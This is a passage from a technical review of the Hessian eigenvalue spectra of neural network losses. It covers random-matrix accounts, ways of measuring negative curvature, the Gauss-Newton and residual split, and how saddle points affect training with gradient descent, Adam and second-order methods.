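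Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, model the Hessian measured on a batch as the true Hessian plus random noise that shrinks with the batch size b. They assume from the outset that nearly all eigenvalues of the true Hessian are zero, so the bulk is an input to the model and not a result. What the model does predict is how a true outlier θ moves as the batch changes:

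measured outlier ≈ θ + α/bᵘ + (β/b²ᵘ)(1/θ + γ/θ²),

where α, β, γ and u are the same for all outliers at a given point in training. They fitted this formula to the five largest eigenvalues of three image networks. It matched all three at initialization. By the end of training it still worked for a wide ResNet but failed for VGG16, and for a small fully connected network it was already poor after one pass through the data. They suggest that the last network may be too small for high-dimensional theory. Since the formula has several adjustable constants, its failures are more informative than its successes.

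Arjevani objects that networks with a few dozen parameters already show a bulk and outliers, whereas random matrix theory describes very large matrices. Another objection is that choosing a random ensemble to match a spectrum does not explain why a particular trained network has that spectrum. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compared H, G and R directly with the standard ensembles and found discrepancies.

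Random matrix theory does describe the gaps between neighbouring Hessian eigenvalues in some small networks. In a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries (the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble), neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2021) found the same pattern in the Hessians of several architectures and datasets. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, notes that the networks were very small by modern standards. The thesis also stresses that very different matrices share this pattern of gaps but differ in their overall density of eigenvalues, so the match does not explain why so many eigenvalues lie near zero.

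### Predictions that separate the accounts

Most of these explanations can be true at once, since one network can have redundant layers, inactive units and inputs that hardly vary. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when only one factor changes.

| Change or measurement | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Use more than P/(C − 1) examples | If small samples cause the bulk, it disappears | It remains |
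| Equalize the variance of k input directions and shrink the rest | About k(C − 1) high-curvature directions | 900 for k = 100 on CIFAR-10 |
| Go gradually from linear to ReLU units | Broken symmetries make the former zeros grow as ε² | Nearly all do with two layers; roughly true with three |
| Replace ReLU by GELU, a smooth version of it | Exact zeros that depend on always-on units become nonzero | They do in Arjevani's regression problem |
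| Make the data less symmetric | Repeated eigenvalues split into clusters | They do for Gaussian clusters |
| Measure gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues | Unbroken symmetry gives repeated values; random matrix theory gives repulsion | Repulsion in small trained networks |

The last result rules out an exact symmetry strong enough to make many nonzero eigenvalues repeat. This is consistent with Arjevani, who expects the symmetry to be broken in real networks.

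Measuring the gap requires every eigenvalue, which is infeasible to compute for a large model. The symmetry explanation can be tested with less computation by comparing the average of vᵀHv over random directions v outside the flat subspace of the corresponding linear network with the average over random directions inside it. Each direction requires one Hessian-vector product. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average should be far higher outside the subspace. If the two averages were similar, the linear network's symmetries would not be what makes most directions flat.

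## Measuring negative curvature

Most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network lie close to zero, so a tiny numerical error can change the sign of thousands of them. A claim that a network has "30% negative curvature" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Researchers use at least four measures of negative curvature, which can give very different values for the same spectrum.

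### Four measures on one spectrum

Suppose a Hessian has ten eigenvalues: 100, 10, 2, 0.03, −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04, −0.05 and −30. The last two columns of the table show the effect of making the five tiny negative eigenvalues positive, and of replacing −30 with −0.2.

| Measure | Definition | Original | Tiny negatives made positive | −30 replaced by −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative fraction | Share of eigenvalues below zero | 60% | 10% | 60% |
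| Negative mass | Share of eigenvalues below −0.001 times the largest | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Relative size of the most negative eigenvalue | Its magnitude divided by the largest eigenvalue | 30% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Negative share of curvature | Sum of negative magnitudes divided by the sum of all magnitudes | 21% | 21% | 0.3% |

The negative fraction depends mostly on eigenvalues close to zero, while the last two measures depend almost entirely on a single eigenvalue. Different measures can therefore rank two architectures differently. Ormaniec and colleagues cite Park and Kim (2022) as finding that the Hessians of vision transformers have more negative eigenvalues than those of convolutional networks, but that these are smaller in magnitude. The transformers' losses are therefore further from convex when judged by the number of negative eigenvalues, but closer when judged by their size. If the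 transformers had twice as many negative eigenvalues and each was half as large, the two architectures would have equal negative sums.

The Lanczos algorithm finds the eigenvalues at the ends of a spectrum first, but the negative end can take longer. In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) studied a convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters. Computing the Hessian's three most negative eigenvalues took much more work than computing its 20 largest positive ones, because the positive ones were far larger in magnitude.

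The negative share is ½(1 − T/A), where T is the sum of the eigenvalues and A is the sum of their magnitudes. The average of vᵀHv over random vectors gives T, and the Lanczos weights give an estimate of A. In the earlier two-step Lanczos example, the estimated negative fraction was 56% and the true fraction was 33%, but the estimated share was 15% and the true share was 17%. The share was more accurate because eigenvalues near zero, which Lanczos resolves worst, added little to it. In a large model they may add a lot. If 168 million eigenvalues fell off with rank k as k^(−0.65) throughout, the largest million would account for only about a sixth of the sum of their magnitudes, so a short Lanczos run could not determine the share.

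### A threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue

Podorozhny gives two reasons for setting the threshold at −0.001 times the largest eigenvalue instead of at a fixed number. First, multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue by the same constant. If one group averages the loss over 1,024 tokens and another sums it, the second group's eigenvalues are 1,024 times as large. With a fixed cutoff of −0.1, the first group would count one negative eigenvalue in the example above and the second would count six. With the relative cutoff, both groups would count one.

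The second reason is that the estimates cannot resolve the signs of eigenvalues in the bulk near zero. In the ten-class image network with 410,880 parameters, at least 98% of the eigenvalues of G are exactly zero when G is computed on 1,000 images. Rounding would give these zeros roughly random signs, so a raw count would classify about 49% of the eigenvalues as negative, even though G has no negative eigenvalues. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found that extra width mostly adds eigenvalues near zero, which can make the problem worse.

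Because a relative threshold scales with the sharpness, the measured negative mass can change even when the negative eigenvalues do not. If the largest eigenvalue in the example rose from 100 to 40,000, the cutoff would move to −40 and the negative mass would fall from 10% to zero. A report of negative mass should therefore include the largest eigenvalue and the results for several thresholds, such as 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², as far as the number of Lanczos steps allows.

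### The limit set by R

Since H = G + R and G has no negative eigenvalues for squared error or cross-entropy, H cannot have more negative eigenvalues than R. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose H has k negative eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors span a k-dimensional space in which vᵀHv is negative for every nonzero v.
2. In that space vᵀRv = vᵀHv − vᵀGv. Since vᵀGv is never negative, vᵀRv is negative too.
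3. If R had fewer than k negative eigenvalues, its other eigenvectors would span more than P − k dimensions. That space would have to share a nonzero vector with the k-dimensional one, and vᵀRv would be both negative and non-negative for this vector, which is impossible.

By the same reasoning, R also limits how negative the eigenvalues of H can be. The k-th most negative eigenvalue of H is never below the k-th most negative eigenvalue of R. H therefore has no more eigenvalues below any given negative cutoff than R has, and the sum of its negative eigenvalues is no more negative than R's.

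The number of negative eigenvalues of H is also at least the number for R minus the rank of G, because G can cancel negative curvature only in as many dimensions as its rank. In the network with 410,880 parameters, measured on 1,000 images, the rank of G is at most 9,000, so the negative fractions of H and R differ by at most 2.2 percentage points. In such a network, the negative fraction of H depends mainly on R and is a poor measure of the balance between R and G.

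In a plain ReLU network, the diagonal blocks of R are zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless R is itself zero, it therefore has negative eigenvalues, and their total magnitude equals that of the positive ones. For attention, however, Ormaniec and colleagues derive formulas in which the value block of R is zero but the query and key blocks are not, so negative curvature can arise within a single weight matrix.

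### How R shrinks as the errors shrink

Each term in R is multiplied by a prediction error, so R is zero when the network fits every target exactly. Near a perfect fit, the loss function affects how fast R shrinks as the loss falls. With cross-entropy, when the network gives the correct label a probability p near 1, the loss and the error are both about 1 − p. R therefore shrinks in proportion to the loss if the second derivatives stay about the same size. With squared error, the error is proportional to the square root of the loss, so R shrinks more slowly.

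*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts and finds a linear relationship between the training loss and the sum of the negative eigenvalues. In its simplified model, some parameters have an optimal value of zero, and the others only change how steeply the loss rises around that value. Training leaves the first group slightly off zero, which gives the loss some curvature, possibly negative, along the other parameters. This curvature is proportional to the squared distance from zero and therefore to the loss.

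The model assumes that the valley of solutions is straight. In the f = uv example the valley bends, and at u = v = 1.1 the negative eigenvalue is −0.21, equal in size to the error. Here the negative curvature falls only as the square root of the loss.

### Errors that average to zero

A language model cannot predict every next token, since many continuations are possible, so its errors never all vanish. But R can still vanish when averaged over the whole distribution of text. For a context x, let qₐ(x) be the true probability that the next token is a, and pₐ(x) the probability that the model gives it. The error for token a is pₐ − 1 when a occurs and pₐ otherwise, which averages to pₐ − qₐ. Therefore

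R = average over contexts of Σₐ (pₐ(x) − qₐ(x)) ∇²fₐ(x).

If the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context, R is zero, H equals G and there is no negative curvature. For example, if the text records tosses of a fair coin and the model gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, every prediction is off by ½, but the errors average to zero.

In a finite sample, prediction errors cancel only partly. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 0.5 probability of heads for a fair coin, and six of ten tosses land heads. Its average error for heads, the predicted probability minus the outcome, is −0.1. With 1,000 tosses, the average error is typically about 0.016 in size. Even a perfect model can therefore show negative curvature on a small sample of text.

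Calibration in the usual sense isn't enough to make R vanish. It only requires, for example, that events the model gives a 50% probability happen half the time. Suppose a model gives heads 50% for two equally common coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. The model is calibrated, but pₐ − qₐ for heads is −0.2 in one context and 0.2 in the other, so R vanishes only if the second-derivative terms from the two contexts cancel.

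### Loss and the negative fraction at critical points

Early interest in negative eigenvalues came from a theory of random functions. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether neural networks follow a result that Bray and Dean proved in 2007 for random Gaussian functions of many variables. At a critical point of such a function, the Hessian's eigenvalues form a semicircle-shaped distribution. Where the function's value (the loss, for a network) is low, the whole semicircle lies above zero. At critical points with higher values, the semicircle sits lower and a larger fraction of the eigenvalues is negative. Critical points that deviate far from this relationship become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows, so almost every local minimum has a value close to the lowest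 possible.

Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, both reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Gradient descent moves away from saddle points, so they searched with Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue and so moves towards critical points of every kind. For the digits they ran 200 searches, half from random weights and half from slightly perturbed points on training runs. For CIFAR-10 they started from 100 networks at different stages of training. Critical points with a larger fraction of negative eigenvalues had higher training error, as the theory predicts. But the eigenvalues had a large peak at zero instead of forming the predicted semicircle, so the measured negative fraction depends on how the eigenvalues closest to zero are counted.

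Some of these points may not have been critical points. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) found that the usual search methods often end at, or pass through, points where the gradient is nonzero and lies along a direction with no curvature. For example, the loss x + ½y² has no critical point, but its gradient, (1, y), is shortest where y = 0, so a method that tries to shorten the gradient gets stuck there. The observed link between loss and negative fraction remains, but this finding weakens the comparison with a theory that covers only critical points.

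Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, used the split H = G + R for squared error to derive how the fraction of negative eigenvalues at critical points depends on the loss. As Baskerville and colleagues summarize it, the derivation treats the data and weights as independent and normally distributed, and G and R as random matrices of two standard types with unrelated eigenvectors. It predicts that all critical points below a certain loss are minima. Above that threshold, while the negative fraction is small, it grows as the excess loss (the loss minus the threshold) to the power 3/2. Doubling the excess loss should therefore multiply the number of negative eigenvalues by about 2.8. The power is 3/2 because the density of eigenvalues falls to zero as a square root at its lower edge, so if the edge moves a distance d below zero, the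 fraction of eigenvalues below zero is proportional to d^(3/2). Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported the prediction. The shape of the spectrum also depends strongly on the ratio of parameters to data points.

Liao and Mahoney object that real networks are far from meeting these assumptions. For example, G and R are not independent, because they come from the same data and weights. Without assuming independence, they analyze a one-layer model whose Hessian has a large fraction of negative eigenvalues. The task, known as phase retrieval, is to recover hidden weights w* from the squares (w*·x)². With h = w·x, h* = w*·x and the loss (h*² − h²)²/4, each example contributes (3h² − h*²)xxᵀ to the Hessian, where 2h² comes from G and h² − h*² comes from R. An example therefore adds negative curvature when the model's output h² is less than a third of its target h*². In Liao and Mahoney's simulation,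 this holds for about 55% of examples, and the average eigenvalue is about −1. At w = w*, R is zero and there is no negative curvature.

### Negative eigenvalues in trained networks

As training lowers the loss, the spectrum tends to shift towards positive values. Dauphin and colleagues observed this shift in small networks with all three optimizers they compared. But both Sagun and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues still found small negative eigenvalues at low training loss. Alain and colleagues tracked the extreme eigenvalues on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The largest positive ones stabilized on both datasets, but the most negative one changed differently on each.

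The directions of negative curvature were also less stable than those of high positive curvature. Alain and colleagues took the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at step 2,500 on the digits and found that the curvature along it was often positive at other times in training. Two checkpoints can therefore have similar spectra without having negative curvature in the same directions. The negative curvature was confined to short distances. When they fitted a parabola to the loss over a longer stretch of each eigenvector, the fitted curvature was higher than the eigenvalue, and the gap was much larger for negative eigenvalues. A finite difference with too long a step can therefore miss negative curvature.

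Two networks can have almost the same training loss and very different amounts of negative curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, measured two image classifiers that label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly:

| | ResNet-56 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 855,770 | 6,956,298 |
| Training loss | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
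| Largest eigenvalue | 5,007.9 | 1,937.5 |
| Most negative eigenvalue | −16.4 | −109.1 |
| Ratio of magnitudes | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The ratio is 17 times larger for DenseNet-121 even though its loss is slightly lower. R can be large even when the errors are small, because it also contains the second derivatives of the outputs. The two architectures may also scale their layers differently, which affects both eigenvalues, so this comparison cannot show that size makes the larger network less convex.

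### Why saddles look like minima along random directions

Researchers often picture a loss landscape by plotting the loss over a plane spanned by two random directions. Both of these classifiers appear to sit at the bottom of a bowl in such plots. When Böttcher and Wheeler instead used the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest and most negative eigenvalues, the plots showed a saddle.

A random direction v mixes all the eigenvectors of the Hessian H. If the entries of v are independent with mean zero and variance one, the mean of vᵀHv is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the entries are also normally distributed, the standard deviation of vᵀHv is √2 times the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The mean is therefore √(PR/2) standard deviations from zero, where PR is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The larger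 PR is, the less likely a random direction is to reveal curvature of the opposite sign to the mean.

Böttcher and Wheeler tried this on artificial saddle points whose eigenvalues are all 1 or −1, apart from a single zero.

| Positive | Negative | Average curvature | Standard deviation | Random planes showing a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 45 | About 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 60 | About 0.5% |
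| 800 | 200 | 600 | 45 | Almost none |

In the second row, 44% of the directions curve down, but only about one plot in 200 shows it. A bowl in a random plot shows that positive curvature outweighs negative curvature in total, but a large fraction of the eigenvalues can still be negative. Random directions can still be used to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, but finding negative ones requires a method that searches for them, such as Lanczos.

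### Language models

Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-parameter model and concluded that it had not memorized the text. This inference is partly sound, because if the model had predicted every token with certainty, R would be zero and H could have no negative eigenvalues. But the absence of negative eigenvalues would not show that the model had memorized the text, because G can outweigh R on text that the model has never seen. The loss is a more direct test of memorization and needs only a forward pass.

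Granziol and Juarev say that the negative eigenvalues indicate directions of steep descent and suggest that they may be connected to hallucination. However, steepness depends on the gradient, and a negative eigenvalue shows only that the slope decreases along the corresponding eigenvector. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the model had on average about 30 earlier tokens to predict from, and large errors are likely even for a model that predicts long documents well. Because Granziol and Juarev did not know the training data, they could not compare text the model had seen with text it had not.

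Ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization cannot measure the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, and the run's short finite-difference step casts doubt on the eigenvalues' estimated sizes. It is reasonable to expect some negative curvature on this text, but the measurement does not establish how much there is or whether it reflects a lack of memorization. A stronger test would use a model with public training data and compare passages from that data with new ones of the same length and style, using the same number of tokens.

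The Lanczos runs of Meterez and colleagues, which use many more iterations, give stronger evidence. In their preconditioned Hessian, negative eigenvalues match the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and exceed them at 1,024. These negative eigenvalues lie almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the MLP blocks.

Preconditioning leaves the number of negative eigenvalues unchanged, but it can greatly change their relative size. Suppose H has eigenvalues of 100 and −0.01 along two coordinates, and Adam's divisors for them are 10 and 0.0001. The preconditioned eigenvalues are then 10 and −100. The negative eigenvalue's magnitude goes from a ten-thousandth of the positive one's to ten times it, and the negative mass at a relative threshold of 0.001 goes from zero to one half.

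Meterez and colleagues suspect neurons that rarely activate, and these would have such small divisors. The researchers describe the same effect for rare tokens, whose embeddings receive no gradient while the tokens are absent. Adam's constant ε, which was 10⁻⁸ in these runs, is the only lower bound on the divisor. The explanation fits the location of the eigenvectors but remains a hypothesis. One test would be to leave the weights of nearly inactive neurons out of the Hessian and see whether the large negative eigenvalues disappear.

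### Spurious negative values

Finite differences can produce many negative curvature values. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, measured curvature within single layers, along directions taken from the gradient. Half of the finite-difference values were negative, and Calvo rejected these as spurious. The gradient's strength along each direction explained only about 17% of the variation in the finite-difference values. With exact Hessian-vector products, it explained a median of 98% across the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, so Calvo used only the exact products.

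If noise is equally likely to be positive or negative and is much larger than the true curvature, about half of the measured values will be negative. A negative fraction near 50% is therefore a reason to check the step size and precision. The result may still be correct, since R alone can have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

Three tests can separate real negative curvature from artefacts:

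- Run the same Lanczos code on G, with the same examples and precision. G has no negative eigenvalues, so any clearly negative estimate is an error. This does not test finite differences of the gradient, because computing products with G requires a different method.
- Take the estimated eigenvector v for the most negative eigenvalue, scale it to length one, and compute [L(θ + tv) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − tv)]/t² for several small values of t. The result should settle near the eigenvalue. This needs only loss values, so it is independent of the code that computes the products.
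- Repeat the second test on new examples from the same source. Lanczos picks out the direction that curves down most on the original sample, which exaggerates the effect of sampling noise. If the negative curvature disappears on the new examples, it came from the sample.

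## What negative curvature does to training

A negative eigenvalue justifies changing a training run only if the run has stalled and moving along the eigenvector lowers the loss more than ordinary steps would with the same compute. Gradient descent speeds up along a direction of negative curvature, but when the eigenvalue is close to zero, this speedup can take longer than the whole run.

### Escape time on a quadratic saddle

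Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, begin with a quadratic saddle, where the component along each eigenvector evolves separately. With learning rate η, a component that starts at c₀ along an eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − ηλ)ᵏc₀ after k steps. If λ is negative, the component reaches size c after

k = ln(c/c₀) / ln(1 + η|λ|)

steps. With η = 0.1, growing from a millionth to 1 takes 145 steps for a curvature of −1 and about 138,000 for −0.001. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle makes both times only 1.5 times as long, so the curvature matters far more than the starting point.

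Moving along a direction of weaker negative curvature also lowers the loss less. If the curvature stays constant, moving a distance of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 for a curvature of −1 and by 0.0005 for −0.001. But the curvature may turn positive along the way. If it changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, some step along the eigenvector is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least ⅔|λ|³/ρ², where λ is the curvature at the starting point. With ρ = 1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.67 for a curvature of −1 and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for −0.001, though the actual reduction can be much larger.

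The gradient of a trained network is usually not zero. If the slope along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ is g, gradient descent with learning rate η moves about ηgk along it in k steps, as it would on a straight slope, until k approaches 1/(η|λ|). For λ = −0.001 and η = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. A much shorter run would go almost the same way if λ were zero.

### The case that saddles slow training

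Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, not poor local minima, are the main obstacle in training. In random Gaussian functions, the ratio of saddle points to local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gradient descent moves away from a saddle, but slowly where the curvature is weak, and the resulting plateau in the loss can look like a local minimum.

Dividing by the eigenvalue, as Newton's method does, removes the dependence on the size of the curvature but reverses the step where the eigenvalue is negative, which is why the method moves towards saddles. A common remedy, damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue to make them all positive, which shortens the steps along weakly curved directions. The saddle-free Newton method that Dauphin and colleagues proposed divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue instead:

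step = −|H|⁻¹∇L.

They derived the formula by asking how far to trust a linear approximation of the loss. For a step δ, this approximation differs from the quadratic one by ½|δᵀHδ|, which is at most ½δᵀ|H|δ. Minimizing the linear approximation with a limit on that bound gives the formula, up to a constant factor.

The table compares how many steps a component takes to grow from a millionth to 1 under each method, on a saddle with eigenvalues of −1 and −0.001.

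| Method | Curvature −1 | Curvature −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 145 | 138,000 |
| Newton | Never (jumps to the saddle) | Never (jumps to the saddle) |
| Newton, adding 1.1 to each eigenvalue | 6 | 15,200 |
| Saddle-free Newton | 20 | 20 |

For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues applied saddle-free Newton within a subspace of 500 directions from a Lanczos run. They trained an autoencoder with seven hidden layers on handwritten digits until SGD stalled at a squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton then reduced the error to 0.57; the previous best was 0.69. A small recurrent network for text also improved after the switch and ended with fewer negative eigenvalues, whereas damped Newton from the same point helped little.

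That comparison suggests that negative curvature has an effect but does not isolate that effect, because damping also shortens the steps along directions of weak positive curvature. Saddle-free steps also take a lot of computation, since each new 500-dimensional subspace requires about as much as 1,000 gradients on the same data.

### Why gradient descent seldom gets stuck

A strict saddle is a critical point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle if the learning rate is below 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the size of the curvature. This holds on a quadratic saddle because gradient descent converges to the saddle only if the start has exactly zero component along every negative eigenvector.

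This theorem does not limit how long the escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which gradient descent passes close to many saddles in turn. Leaving one saddle shrinks the component needed to leave the next. In the paper's two-dimensional example, x₁² − x₂² with a learning rate of ¼, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. At those rates, each escape in a chain would take about 1.7 times as long as the one before, so the twentieth would take about 27,000 times as long as the first.

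Small random displacements prevent this build-up. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that with them, the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. The guarantee is for reaching a point where the gradient is no longer than ε and no eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). It therefore allows small negative eigenvalues. With ρ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, for example, an eigenvalue of −0.01 meets the condition. The bound on the number of steps grows roughly as ε⁻² for exact gradients. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives ε⁻⁴ for minibatch gradients with added noise.

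Ordinary training adds no artificial noise, but minibatch gradients fluctuate. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) measured the component of these gradients along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, in networks for handwritten digits. Random noise of fixed length has a smaller component along any one direction in a larger network, but the minibatch gradients' component remained substantial at every width and depth they tested. It was also larger when the eigenvalue was more negative.

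These measurements were taken at random weights, where the average gradient also contributes, so the push could be larger or smaller at an actual saddle. Noise also mainly supplies the starting displacement c₀, so if the curvature is −0.001, growth from a millionth still takes over 100,000 steps.

Littwin and Wolf (2020), in *On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the loss seldom curves downward along the gradient during SGD, even though the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. They argue that this is because the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the residual term R in overparameterized networks with standard initialization. This would explain how training makes progress despite negative curvature, but it leaves open whether the optimizer misses achievable reductions in loss.

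### Stepping along negative directions

Alain and colleagues measured those missed reductions in their 3.3-million-parameter network for handwritten digits. They trained it with RMSProp, which rescales coordinates much as Adam does, and computed eigenvectors from both ends of the spectrum at several checkpoints. For each eigenvector v, they searched for the α that minimized L(θ − α(g·v)v), where g is the gradient. If the loss is quadratic along v with positive curvature λ, the best α is 1/λ.

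The best measured step size α was close to 1/λ for positive eigenvalues. For negative eigenvalues, it was unrelated to λ and much larger than 1/|λ|, the value that saddle-free Newton uses. A quadratic model has no best step size in these directions because it falls without limit. Along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, the model was badly wrong once α exceeded about 0.05.

The largest single reductions in loss came from directions of negative curvature, but directions of positive curvature gave a larger total reduction because there were many more of them. As training went on, the possible reduction along positive directions shrank while the possible reduction along negative directions stayed about the same, so RMSProp was not making use of the negative directions.

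This is the best direct evidence that negative curvature can be worth using, but it comes from one small network and covers only the training loss. The search also left out the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, which make up more than 99.99% of the total. Alain and colleagues proposed an optimizer that would track the most negative eigenvector and alternate steps along it with ordinary ones, but they did not try it. Since these eigenvectors change during training, a gain at one checkpoint does not show that repeated steps would help enough to justify the computation needed to find the eigenvectors.

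Böttcher and Wheeler also concluded that moving along directions of negative curvature can reduce the loss substantially after training. But their two classifiers already fitted the training images almost perfectly, so their training loss had little room to fall.

### Adam on image-fitting networks

Podorozhny trained networks to reproduce a single image by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. Each training step used the whole image, so there was no minibatch noise to help the networks leave a saddle. To see where the remaining gradient pointed, Podorozhny measured how much of its squared length lay in stiff, flat and negative directions. These are defined by their eigenvalues as fractions of the largest eigenvalue. Stiff directions are above 0.1, flat directions are between −0.001 and 0.001, and negative directions are below −0.001, which is also the threshold for negative mass. Directions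 between 0.001 and 0.1 have no label.

The table gives results from late in training for two architectures, SIREN and FINER, which both use periodic activation functions.

| Problem | Negative mass | Gradient in flat directions | Adam compared with a second-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-frequency target, SIREN-type network | 92% | 0.0% | Reaches the limit of numerical precision |
| 3D shape, SIREN | 67% | 0.0% | Comparable |
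| 3D shape, FINER | 68% | 0.1% | Error 5.5 times as large |
| Image, FINER | 19% | 0.0% | 59.5 decibels worse |

Negative mass alone does not predict a stall. The two 3D networks have almost the same negative mass but different outcomes, and Adam did best on the problem with the most negative mass. In every case, nearly all of the gradient lay in the unlabelled directions of moderate positive curvature. The flat share for the 3D SIREN had reached 69% before returning to zero. Podorozhny interprets this as a stall that Adam overcame.

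Podorozhny concludes that Adam converged to a saddle on the FINER image. Adam reached 67.7 decibels after 100,000 steps, while a method that can follow negative curvature reached 125.5. But Adam was still improving slowly. With a million steps it reached 78.2 decibels, so its squared error fell to about a ninth or less of its earlier value. The second-order method also handles positive curvature differently, so its advantage does not show that a saddle caused Adam's lower result.

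The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Podorozhny defines the condition number as the largest eigenvalue divided by the magnitude of the lowest, and reports 54,000 for the FINER image. The lowest eigenvalue would then be too close to zero to count as negative under the 0.001 threshold, yet 19% of eigenvalues are reportedly negative by that threshold. The two figures may come from different checkpoints, or "lowest" may mean smallest in magnitude.

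### Training with rounded weights

Quantization-aware training prepares a language model to run with weights of only a few bits. It keeps precise weights W, rounds them to Q(W) to compute the loss, and applies the resulting gradient to W. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this training slowed near saddle points. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 3-bit weights, the share of Hessian eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps. The rest included similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. With 1-bit weights, 63% were in this range and the largest magnitude was below 1, compared with about 6 for 3-bit weights.

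The method adds random noise to W before rounding and occasionally moves W part of the way towards Q(W). It reached the same training loss in 1.5 to 4 times fewer steps. With 1-bit weights, it lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 16.9 to 15.3. Removing the noise raised perplexity to 16.0, and removing the moves towards Q(W) raised it to 16.5.

The evidence that saddles caused the slowdown is weaker. The original full-precision model has a similar mix of positive and negative eigenvalues, so this mix is not specific to slow training. The near-zero range is fixed, so more eigenvalues fall inside it when the whole spectrum shrinks. Li and colleagues explain the resets as adding a positive constant to every eigenvalue, but this would weaken negative curvature and slow an escape along it. Rounding also makes the true loss constant between jumps, so the measured Hessian describes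 the substitute gradients used in training. The method is useful for low-bit training whether or not saddles caused the slowdown.

### Predicting late pretraining without negative curvature

Meterez and colleagues tested whether an approximation with no negative curvature could predict the pretraining of their 150-million-parameter language model. At each of several checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a convex approximation that leaves out R and continued training on it for up to another 10% of the token budget, with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. They then measured the true loss of the resulting weights. One approximation linearized the network but kept the cross-entropy loss. The other was a quadratic with the Gauss-Newton matrix G as its curvature.

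The table shows how long each approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the full token budget. Each cell gives the value for the quadratic first, then the value for the linearized network.

| Batch size | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 4.5 | 9.0 / 10.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.9 / 3.5 | 8.4 / 10.0 |
| 1,024 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 4.8 / 7.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

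Late in training, negative curvature is not needed to predict the loss over these windows. R is still nonzero, because the Hessian of the same model has negative eigenvalues. R could also affect which weights training reaches without changing the loss much, or matter over longer periods. Each test starts from a checkpoint that real training produced, and that checkpoint already reflects any effect R had earlier.

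The early failures do not show that R is important either. The linearized network usually stays accurate for longer than the quadratic, although both omit R, so some of the quadratic's error comes from approximating the cross-entropy. Linearizing also holds the first derivatives of the outputs constant, whereas they change as the real network learns. A direct test would add the second derivatives of the outputs back to the linearized network and check whether its predictions stay accurate for longer. Meterez and colleagues leave a detailed study of R to future work.

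### Tests before changing a run

For someone with a stalled run and a negative eigenvalue λ, four tests can help decide whether to act:

- Multiply |λ| by the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. If the result is p, gradient descent will multiply the component by about eᵖ, provided that the curvature persists. If p is well below 1, ordinary training will hardly exploit the direction. For Adam, use the preconditioned eigenvalue.
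- Search in both directions along the eigenvector, using examples that played no part in finding it. Compare the reduction in loss with that from ordinary training for the same compute, including the Lanczos run.
- If training uses the full dataset at every step, add a small random displacement and continue. This costs almost nothing and is enough to leave a saddle with strong negative curvature.
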